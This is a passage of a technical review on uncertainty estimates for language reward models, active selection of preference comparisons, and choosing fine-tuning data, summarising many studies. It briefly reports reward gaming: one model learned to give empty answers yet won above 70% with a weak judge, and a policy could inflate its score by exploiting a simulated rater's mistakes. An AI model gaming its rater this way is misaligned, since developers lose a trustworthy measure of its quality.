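In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tuned it on human comparisons of summaries. They randomly weighted each comparison 2 or 0 for each copy, so that every copy learned from a different half of the data. The main model had 417 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

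They then used the ensemble to choose its own training data. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one for labelling, until they had 4,096 labels. One rule picked the comparison on which the copies' predictions varied most. Another picked the one with the least certain prediction, and a third used the highest reward predicted by a randomly chosen copy. None of the rules did significantly better than picking at random.

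Either the selection rules or the uncertainty estimates could have been at fault. To find out which, Gleave and Irving trained a separate reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from that model, so they could calculate the exact error of each prediction. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with three copies and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42 copies. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

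The averaged predictions were still well calibrated, meaning raters chose the favoured summary about as often as predicted. This can happen because calibration tests total uncertainty, which includes people's frequent disagreement about which summary is better. A model can correctly predict, on average, how raters will divide without identifying which of its predictions would change with more data.

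Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too alike. All of them inherit the same representation of language, so if the pretrained model can't distinguish a genuine quotation from an invented one, every copy will probably score the two alike. A little algebra shows how much this can hide. Suppose each copy's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. Then for n copies:

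expected disagreement = (1 − ρ)σ²

expected squared error of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement is 0.1σ² while the squared error is 0.91σ². Adding copies barely reduces the error, because they share most of it. Disagreement would still rank comparisons correctly by error if the shared part were the same for every comparison, but the shared part can vary widely between pairs of summaries, and disagreement doesn't measure it.

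Starting from one pretrained model saves a great many labels but makes the copies similar. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several models, which is expensive. Their study covered only summarisation, where random selection may be hard to beat, and used a fixed pool of comparisons, which may have held few very informative ones.

### Bayesian estimates for part of the network

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single setting, and the BALD formulas then give the expected information gain of a question. But this distribution is impractically large for a language model. Even a Gaussian needs a covariance matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) says that no tractable estimator exists for the mutual information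 between a language model's weights and its predictions.

Researchers therefore treat only part of the network this way. The simplest choice is the last layer, with the earlier layers fixed. This captures uncertainty about how to weigh the features the network already has, but not about whether they are the right features.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let the weights in every layer of the reward model vary, but only in a few directions. They first train the model briefly on a small set of comparisons, record how the weights move, and find the main directions of movement. They then keep a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions along those directions. They update it after each new answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. They can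 draw as many reward models from the distribution as they like and choose the question with the highest expected information gain.

In simulated control tasks, this method matched or beat ensembles and three other methods on both label efficiency and calibration, and ran much faster. Zhou and Biyik didn't test it on language models. It doesn't measure uncertainty along directions outside the chosen subspace, and a short warm-up on little data may not reveal the directions that matter.

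Other shortcuts avoid storing a distribution. *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) used dropout, which runs one reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the scores vary. Epistemic neural networks imitate a large ensemble by feeding random inputs to a small added network. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) assumes that the model is equally unsure of every weight, so the estimate depends only on how sensitive the prediction is to the weights. This takes a single forward and backward pass, but it doesn't distinguish weights that the data determined precisely from weights that the data didn't affect. How well the estimate predicted whether answers were correct depended on the benchmark.

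### Do the estimates separate ignorance from ambiguity?

Most tests of these methods use questions with one right answer, where any spread in a model's answers is a sign of ignorance. Tomov and colleagues tested what happens when several answers are right. They define reducible uncertainty as the divergence of the model's answer probabilities p from the true ones p*:

total uncertainty = entropy of p* (irreducible) + divergence of p from p* (reducible)

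A formula that uses only the model's answer probabilities provably cannot separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, Holloway and Johansson. If the question doesn't specify the film and both answers are equally likely, the reducible uncertainty is zero. If the question specifies the 1967 film, so only one answer is correct, the reducible uncertainty is 1 bit. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is also the same.

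An ensemble has the same problem. If half its members assign all their probability to Holloway and the other half to Johansson, they disagree as much as they can, even though their average prediction is exactly right for the ambiguous question.

Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer probabilities by counting how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. For the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the estimates were 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each estimator correctly ranked two questions by their reducible uncertainty, where random guessing would score 0.5.

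| Estimator | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA\*) | Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe on the model's internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The last row matters for reward models because its three models came from different companies and were pretrained separately, the diversity that Gleave and Irving's ensemble lacked. The estimator in that row worked very well for questions with one answer but was useless for questions with several. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators did worse than chance, because a wide spread of answers often meant that the model had learned all the correct answers.

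This definition of reducible uncertainty is disputable. A model that always names "heat" as a part of the fire triangle is never wrong, but the definition gives it a large reducible uncertainty because its answers don't match Wikipedia's proportions. Other ways of counting gave similar proportions, but that doesn't show that a good model should reproduce them.

*Why Don't You Know?* avoids this difficulty by scoring only whether answers are acceptable. It contains 539 questions in three versions: one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that lacks a detail needed to answer it. GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.921 on the single-answer version, 0.625 when several answers were right, and 0.662 on a mixture of single-answer and incomplete questions.

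Uncertainty estimates can be too high when a question has several suitable answers and too low when a question leaves out a detail. A model that gives each of eight suitable answers equally often has an entropy of 3 bits, even though none of its answers is wrong. When a detail is missing, models tend to settle on one interpretation, which makes them look confident. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, but the prompt told it to provide only the answer, which probably discouraged it from asking.

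Newer models have the same problem. The paper scored uncertainty estimates for GPT-5.6 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of answers and 0 is a random one. When questions had several right answers, the score for the model's stated confidence fell from 0.478 to 0.209, and the score for counting distinct meanings among sampled answers fell from 0.340 to −0.029. For two of the smaller, older models, some estimators did slightly better on multi-answer questions. The paper suggests that these models may know only one of the valid answers and repeat it, in which case the estimates look better because the models know less.

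Combining measures of uncertainty improves the estimates somewhat. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested five small models on ambiguous questions. Disagreement with other models predicted correctness poorly by itself, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.64 (0.5 is chance), but adding it to agreement among a model's own answers improved the AUROC for four of the five models.

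There is also limited evidence that models represent the two kinds of uncertainty differently. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise uncertainty. Probes trained on artificially induced ignorance beat the baseline in 11 of 12 settings. Those trained on ambiguous questions beat it in only 8, and often became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If models represented ignorance and ambiguity in the same way, the training should have carried over better. However, the weak probe results in the table show that it is hard to turn this difference into a reliable estimator.

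### What reinforcement learning does to the signal

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities that most of these estimates use. Suppose a model faces a type of problem where answer A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40%, and it can't tell which case it has. If it answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes it towards always answering A. The entropy of its answers falls from 0.97 bits to zero, although it still can't tell the cases apart and is wrong 40% of the time.

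In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers. Entropy dropped steeply early in training, a pattern that researchers call entropy collapse. Before training, the model generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, which made the model's confidence less useful for spotting mistakes.

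Jin and colleagues also varied a term in the objective that rewards or penalises entropy. The run that penalised entropy became the most overconfident, followed by the runs with ordinary training, a small entropy bonus and a larger bonus. The severity of entropy collapse followed a similar order. This is decent evidence that entropy collapse and overconfidence are linked, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and Jin and colleagues describe the correlation only as potential.

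Accuracy can improve without a collapse in entropy. When the bonus was adjusted during training to keep entropy near its starting level, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and ended above that of ordinary training. Entropy also didn't predict performance reliably. Its rank correlation with average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024 but −0.89 on a coding benchmark.

Results from Tomov and colleagues give a rougher comparison of models before and after instruction tuning. On single-answer questions, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama. The linear probe's score improved for all three. Post-training may therefore make the answer probabilities less informative about uncertainty while preserving more of that information inside the model.

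### When a ranking is enough

A developer choosing comparisons for raters only needs to rank them correctly by information gain. If the true gains from three comparisons are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits, a developer who estimates them at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 bits will still choose the best one. As with BALD, the ranking has to be based on reducible uncertainty rather than total uncertainty.

To decide whether to ask for human feedback at all, a developer needs uncertainty estimates whose values are accurate, not just their ranking, because the gain has to be compared with the cost of asking. The values must also be accurate if they are used as a reward. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one type of question and 50% on another, but its estimated confidence is 95% and 90%. These estimates rank the two types correctly. But if the reward for an answer equals the estimated confidence and the reward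 for admitting ignorance is 0.7, the policy will learn to answer both types. With accurate estimates, it would learn to admit ignorance on both.

Estimates can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong in a particular case. In Dai and colleagues' peer-review simulation, 24.1% of papers are accepted. A forecaster who gives every paper a 24.1% chance of acceptance is perfectly calibrated, even though one of the example papers has an 86% chance.

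*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) shows that adding a weak uncertainty signal to an objective can make results worse, though its experiment used a simulated robot avoiding obstacles, not a language model. An ensemble's disagreement about what would happen next had a correlation of only 0.11 with collisions. Penalising this disagreement to make the robot safer raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, because the robot moved towards places that were predictable but not safe. Penalising the output of a small model trained on past collisions cut the rate to 14%.

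Wang recommends testing any internal signal against real outcomes before using it as a reward or penalty, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3. This is a low threshold, which the best ensemble in Gleave and Irving's study would have passed with a correlation of 0.36. Training a language model on the signal also changes the probabilities behind it, so a single test isn't enough. Wang also advises checking the signal against outcomes while it is in use.

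## Does asking raters about the comparisons a model is unsure of save labels?

Asking raters about the comparisons a model is unsure of probably saves labels. But the largest reported saving was measured with simulated raters, using a method that also updates the policy while labels are still arriving. Updating this way saves labels even when the comparisons are random. Gleave and Irving's ensemble didn't beat random selection. The saving depends a lot on what the selection rule measures and on whether it chooses prompts or only responses.

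### The loop and its rules

Active preference learning is a loop. On a film-review task, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, ran it like this:

1. Draw the openings of 4,000 reviews at random.
2. Have the policy write two completions for each opening.
3. Score every pair of completions with an acquisition rule.
4. Ask the rater (here GPT-4) which completion is better in each of the 128 top-scoring pairs.
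5. Train the policy on all the labels collected so far, then return to step 1.

Researchers disagree mostly about step 3. The simplest rule favours prompts for which the policy's responses have high entropy. It doesn't take raters' preferences into account, so it may pick a request for a poem, where raters would like many different responses equally. Other rules use a reward model's predictions. The table applies three of them to three pairs of responses. It uses a reward model with many heads, which are small output networks that each predict the rater's choice.

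| Pair | Predicted chance that A wins | Average's distance from 50% | Variance between heads | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 50% from every head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed | 90% from half the heads, 10% from the rest | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Clear favourite | 95% from every head | 45 points | 0 | 2.9 |

Ensemble variance, like BALD, selects the disputed pair. A rule that selects predictions near 50% doesn't distinguish that pair from the evenly matched one. A rule that selects large reward gaps picks the pair with a clear favourite, which none of the other rules would choose.

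Double Thompson sampling also uses the heads, but it concentrates on responses that might be the best. It picks a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then tries other heads until one scores a different response highest. The rater compares these two responses. If all the heads give two responses very low scores but differ on which is worse, the variance rule may use a label on that pair, but double Thompson sampling won't.

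### A rule that looks for confident mistakes

Muldrew and colleagues recommended the large-gap rule. They trained with DPO, so they measured the gap in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. They favored large gaps because DPO weights the update for each pair by the chance the model gave the losing response of being preferred. The weight is 0.95 if the model gave that response a 95% chance, but only 0.05 if it gave it a 5% chance.

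This rule is nearly the opposite of asking about comparisons the model is unsure of. But *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which uses the rule as a baseline, describes it as choosing pairs with *low* confidence.

The argument for large gaps has a weakness. An evenly matched pair always gets a weight of 0.5. A pair with a 95% favourite gets a higher weight on average only if the favourite loses more than half the time, which would mean the model does worse than chance on the pairs it is surest about. But the update is this weight times the difference between the two responses' gradients, which is zero if the responses are identical. A large gap guarantees that the responses differ, which may explain some of the rule's success.

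That success was modest. Muldrew and colleagues tested two models of about 800 million parameters, with nine runs per setting. Policy entropy alone did little better than random selection. After 256 labels on the film reviews, the large-gap rule produced completions that beat the original model's 82% of the time, against 76% for random pairs. After 768 labels, its lead had shrunk to two points (90% against 88%). A combination of entropy and gap did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768. The rules performed equally well after the first 128 labels because, before any training, the implied reward of every response is zero, so there are no gaps to rank.

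### Ensembles with a fixed policy

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested rules that do measure reducible uncertainty. They used an epistemic neural network, a reward model that takes an extra input called an epistemic index. Each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function, so how much the rewards vary across index values shows how unsure the model is. In their version, the index selected one of ten small networks, all of which took the same internal representation from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, as input.

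For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses and the acquisition rule chose two. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro stood in for the rater. The researchers kept the policy fixed and tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 100 responses to new prompts.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what ordinary sampling achieved with 30,000. But ordinary sampling is a weak baseline here, because it compares two typical responses, while the test depends on telling apart the best few of 100. Boltzmann exploration corrects for this by favouring responses with high predicted reward, without using uncertainty. It did better than ordinary sampling but fell well short of double Thompson sampling, and this second difference is better evidence that using uncertainty helps.

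The variance rule, which the paper calls infomax, did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about responses that could already be ruled out as the best.

The simulated rater was noisy. When asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average, as you would expect if raters typically split about 74 to 26. Such noise is a particular problem for a rule that selects comparisons with predictions near 50%.

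### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, let the policy learn as well. Their policy was a version of Gemma, an open Google model, with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt it wrote sixteen responses, which makes 120 possible pairs. An epistemic neural network with 100 extra heads predicted the winner of every pair, and the rater saw the pair with the largest variance:

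chosen pair = the pair with the largest variance, across heads, of P(rater prefers A to B)

The paper calls this information-directed exploration, but it is the same rule as infomax. Unlike the older method of information-directed sampling, it doesn't weigh information against the downside of showing someone a worse response.

Each extra head adds the outputs of two small networks, one trained on the labels and one that keeps its random starting weights. The trained network learns to cancel out the random one where there are plenty of labels, so the heads agree there, but the random networks keep the heads' predictions apart where there are few. The extra heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5%, but they all use the same representation of the text, so they have the same weakness as Gleave and Irving's copies.

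After every 64 choices, the method updates the reward model and then the policy. The policy learns from pairs of responses, and the signal for each response is the predicted probability that it beats the other, minus one half. Earlier versions of this procedure improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal.

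With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Offline training means collecting every label on the original model's responses before training begins. The win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers the new model's response to the original model's.

The paper also projects that a million labels would be worth a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold gain. This comes from fitting a curve to each method's results:

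win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be roughly twice as large for the new method as for offline training. The offline curve also has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 it was compared on. And the formula lets the win rate rise towards 100% without ever levelling off below it, whereas every curve in the 2024 study appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. The tenfold figure is a measurement. The 1,000-fold figure is a guess about a range nobody has tested.

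The experiment used a simulated rater instead of people. This was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It sampled its answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the learner's model of the rater used the same formula, so that modeling assumption was guaranteed to be correct. The final win rate also came from the simulated rater, so it would have risen if the policy had learned to exploit the rater's mistakes.

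### How much of the saving came from uncertainty?

Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures, and two of them differ mainly in whether they use uncertainty.

| Procedure | What the rater compares | When the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two responses from the original model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two responses from the latest policy | From scratch after every 25,600 labels |
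| Online | Two of the current policy's sixteen responses, at random | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The two of the sixteen with the largest variance | After every 64 labels |

All the alternatives did much better than offline training. Comparing online training with information-directed training isolates the effect of uncertainty. The information-directed version also had a larger output network, but the researchers found that this didn't help the other procedures. They conclude that online training and uncertainty each bring enormous gains. But the tenfold figure compares information-directed training with offline training, so it measures both changes together, and the researchers don't give a separate figure for uncertainty.

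Part of that share may have little to do with uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two answers teaches the model almost nothing about sentiment.

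Suppose thirteen of the sixteen responses say "positive" and three say "neutral". Then only 39 of the 120 possible pairs, about a third, contrast the two answers. A rule that always picked responses with different meanings would give about three times as many useful comparisons as random selection, without needing a reward model or its 100 heads. Asghari and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

A likely reason the variance rule did so well in 2026, after falling behind in 2024, is that the policy in the 2026 study improved during training. In the 2024 study, the rule chose from 100 responses by a model that didn't improve, so there were always plenty of poor responses to ask raters about. An improving policy produces fewer poor responses, and the labels collected on its current responses are more likely to matter. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the 2026 study didn't include double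 Thompson sampling.

### Random pairs as a strong opponent

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result. The researchers trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, so the responses being compared always came from the current policy. The raters were AI judges, ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. Half the runs used random pairs, and the other half used a rule adapted from Muldrew and colleagues, which keeps the prompts with the highest policy entropy and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward.

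With judges from the GPT-5 family, training on randomly chosen pairs gave the highest win rate in every comparison. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Model | Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
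| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

The results with the other judges were mixed. Some of those judges also readily favored bad answers. In one run, Gemma-2B learned to give empty answers, and its win rate on harmlessness still rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also tracked the models' accuracy on standard benchmarks.

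Active selection seemed to prevent some of these collapses. On the harmlessness task with a safety-trained judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with random pairs and none with active selection. But the standard deviation across the three random runs was 15.9 points, about what would result if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost nothing. On the instruction-following task, some actively selected runs collapsed too. With the weakest judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs. The evidence that active selection makes training more stable comes from a few runs, and other runs contradict it.

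Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This twentyfold increase is a strong objection when the judge is another model whose labels are cheap. It matters less when the judge is a person, because three extra minutes on one GPU may cost less than the labels they save. In these experiments, though, active selection usually didn't save any labels.

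Oh and colleagues call their rule uncertainty-based, but it doesn't measure disagreement between plausible reward models. The term is fair for the step that uses entropy, though policy entropy mostly measures how many different things the policy might write. A large reward gap is a sign of confidence. The study is good evidence against one popular rule, but it provides little evidence about the rule that Asghari and colleagues used.

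### Choosing prompts by how much their responses differ

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, support the idea that contrast between responses matters. For each prompt they sampled five responses, had one reward model predict the winner of every pair, and took the variance of those predictions. Because the predictions all come from one model, this differs from ensemble variance despite the similar name. The measure is highest when the model is certain about every pair.

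They proved that the size of the DPO update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this preference variance. The model therefore can't learn much from a prompt whose responses are all equally good. The bound doesn't show that the model will learn something useful from a prompt with high variance.

The gains were small but fairly consistent. Llama-3.1-8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 36.2% when trained on the half of a prompt set with the highest preference variance, against 34.9% for a random half. On a second prompt set, the figures were 36.2% and 33.6%. In another test, training on the top tenth of prompts gave an unadjusted win rate of 37.0%, while training on all of them peaked at 36.5%. That test didn't include a random tenth for comparison, so it may only show that the other nine tenths of the data added little. The method also needs a good reward model first,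 so it saves labels only for developers who already have one trained on someone else's labels.

*CoAct* shows how easily gains from other changes can be mistaken for gains from selection. It samples eight answers to a question and sends the question to a rater if the answers disagree. If they agree, the most common answer usually becomes the preferred response without anyone checking it. After four rounds of 300 labels each, Llama3-8B scored 43.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 34.6% with random selection. Without the self-labelled pairs and the extra questions that the model wrote for itself, the score fell to 36.4%. Most of the nine-point gain therefore came from the additional training data, and only about two points came from choosing which questions to send to raters.

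One part of *CoAct*'s selection rule does address confident mistakes. Among questions on which the model's answers agreed, it also sent raters those whose internal representations were furthest from those of questions the model had already answered correctly. More than 80% of the answers it flagged this way were wrong, so this distance can reveal mistakes that checking for agreement misses.

Distance also helps reduce redundancy. If a rule scores each pair separately, the top 64 pairs may all cover the same thing, and after the first few are labelled, labels on the rest are wasted. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) combines ensemble uncertainty with a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen.

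### When is a near tie worth a label?

Statisticians also have rules for choosing comparisons, called experimental design. Suppose the reward gap between two responses is a weighted sum of the pair's features. Each label then narrows the plausible range of the weights. D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that shrink the volume of this range the most. G-optimal design chooses those that make the widest confidence interval for any pair's reward gap as narrow as possible.

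Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both designs overlook where the interval lies. Suppose one pair's reward gap is between 0.5 and 2.5 and another's is between −0.2 and 0.4. The first interval is more than three times as wide, but it is entirely above zero, so the learner already knows which response raters prefer. Only the second pair is undecided. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule picks the pair with the highest value of

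remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − distance of the estimated gap from zero

This gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the second, so the rater sees the second. The rule combines the width used in experimental design with ordinary uncertainty sampling's preference for near ties.

The number of labels saved depends on the problem. Suppose there are d unrelated comparisons, all with a reward gap of 1 except for one with a small gap ε. G-optimal design keeps collecting labels on all of them until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The new rule stops collecting labels on each comparison once it is settled, so it needs only on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a smallest gap of 0.1, G-optimal design needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

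For a second, more elaborate algorithm, Zhao and Jun proved the first guarantee of this kind that adapts to the problem's difficulty. The number of labels the algorithm needs depends mainly on the largest ratio of variance to squared reward gap for any pair, under the best possible division of labels among the pairs. They also proved that no method can improve on this main term by more than a constant factor if the true reward gaps are bounded.

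The guarantee assumes that the features are fixed and that a weighted sum of them gives the true reward. Training a language model usually changes the features too. The experiments also kept the features fixed, training only a final layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The labels were stored human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained on comparisons picked by the simpler rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than models trained on comparisons picked at random or by four other rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then stalled. Picking comparisons where the model's predicted preference was near 50% gave slow early progress but eventually caught up.

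Zhao and Jun aim to predict the winner of every pair, but developers don't quite need that. The closest pairs require the most labels, yet a policy loses very little by producing the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses. Zhao and Jun say it is still an open question how a reward model's performance relates to the final language model's.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

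A developer can also use uncertainty to choose a judge for each comparison. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a fast reward model with a slower language model that reasons before it judges. On the hard part of one benchmark, where responses differ in small details and style is misleading, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, but using such a model for every comparison would make training far too slow.

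The reward model takes both responses as input together and estimates the difference in reward. It also measures how far the pair is from its training data. If that distance is above a threshold, the stronger judge decides. The threshold doesn't depend on how close the predicted preference probability is to 50%, because a stronger judge helps mainly with reducible uncertainty.

Estimating the difference directly avoids mistaking disagreement about scores for uncertainty about which response is better. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. The scores vary a lot, so an ensemble of the two would show high uncertainty about each response. But both models predict the same choice, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the scores. The variance rules in the two Google studies also avoid this mistake, because they compare predicted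 choices instead of scores.

Xu and colleagues found that using uncertainty to choose which comparisons to send to the judge gave more accurate preferences and a better final policy than sending the same number at random. This is clean evidence that reducible uncertainty can identify comparisons on which a better judge would help. It doesn't show that the reward model would learn more from labels on those comparisons, which is necessary for saving labels.

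### Why the results conflict, and how to settle it

Asghari and colleagues trained models online, as did Oh and colleagues, and in both studies random pairs from the current policy did well. The two groups disagree about whether selecting pairs adds much. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already know so much from pretraining that a random pair teaches them nearly as much as a chosen one. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was also a modern pretrained model and was only slightly larger than Oh and colleagues' largest.

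| | *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule seeks | Disagreement among 100 heads | High policy entropy, then a large reward gap |
| What the rule chooses | Responses to every prompt in turn | Prompts as well as pairs |
| What learns from the labels | A reward model, which then trains the policy | The policy itself |
| Training prompts | 200,000 | 10,000 |

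The rule is the most obvious difference, but choosing prompts may matter as much. If a rule keeps only high-entropy prompts, the policy is trained on an unusual selection and then tested on ordinary prompts. BALD went wrong in a similar way, by picking examples at the far edges of the data. Asghari and colleagues' rule can't have this problem because it never skips a prompt.

A separate reward model also lets the policy learn more from each label. After every 64 labels, Asghari and colleagues used their reward model to score sixteen responses to each of 128 prompts, half of which no rater had seen, and trained the policy on the results. In DPO, a label affects the policy only through the pair it belongs to. An especially informative label should therefore help more when a reward model can generalise from it. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a reward model and found the results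 uncompetitive, but they didn't report whether uncertainty helped there.

One experiment could separate these explanations by training the same policy with the same online method, the same prompts and the same sixteen responses to each prompt. Only the rule for choosing the pair would vary: random, largest difference in meaning, largest reward gap, closest to 50%, largest ensemble variance, and double Thompson sampling. A second set of runs would repeat this with DPO, and a third would let the rules choose prompts too. One group of people would label the pairs, and another would judge the final responses.

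If selecting pairs by ensemble variance needed fewer labels than selecting them by meaning, the savings would come from uncertainty itself. If it beat only random selection, developers could get the same benefit by discarding near-duplicates. The experiment should also time the raters, because pairs the ensemble disagrees on may be harder to judge. If those pairs take 50% longer, selecting by variance has to save more than a third of the labels to save any rater time.

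## Can uncertainty pick the examples worth fine-tuning on?

Often a developer doesn't need a rater, because the training examples already have answers or a program can check the model's answers. The developer then only has to choose which examples to train on. Training on the examples that are hardest for the model often gives worse results than training on a random sample. Better rules estimate how much the model could learn from an example. These rules help, though in several experiments a random sample, or one chosen only for variety, did about as well.

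### Why the hardest examples can be the worst

The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the supplied answer. A model might give 95% probability to Sterling Holloway having voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book* and the other 5% to Scarlett Johansson. If the dataset says Holloway, the loss is 0.07 bits. If someone entered Johansson by mistake, the loss is 4.3 bits. A rule that picks the examples with the highest loss will therefore choose the mislabeled example for training over the correct one.

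Loss and entropy both handle ambiguous examples poorly, because a question with several good answers keeps scoring highly however long the model trains on it. They also handle duplicates poorly, because identical copies get the same score, so if one is selected, all of them are.

In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) changed 10% of the labels in image datasets at random, then compared selecting the highest-loss images with selecting images at random. Selecting by highest loss picked far more mislabeled images. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, the model trained on high-loss images ended with 4% accuracy, against 50% with random selection. They also point out that a correctly labeled outlier can have a high loss but still be a poor choice, because the model will rarely encounter anything like it.

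Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) found the same problem in language models. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, they tested five difficulty scores on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection was consistently competitive and often did best. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 1% of a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3, a mixture of instructions from many fields. The model scored 6.5% on a Python programming benchmark when trained on the highest-perplexity examples and 30.8% when trained on random ones.

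### Subtracting the loss that will remain

Mindermann and colleagues proposed a score that subtracts the part of the loss that training probably can't remove:

reducible holdout loss = loss under the current model − loss under a model trained on held-out data

The held-out data is a separate sample of the kind of examples the model should do well on. The numbers below are made up to show how the score works for four kinds of example.

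| Example | Loss under current model | Loss under held-out model | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 4.3 | 4.5 | −0.2 |
| Unusual, unlike the held-out data | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

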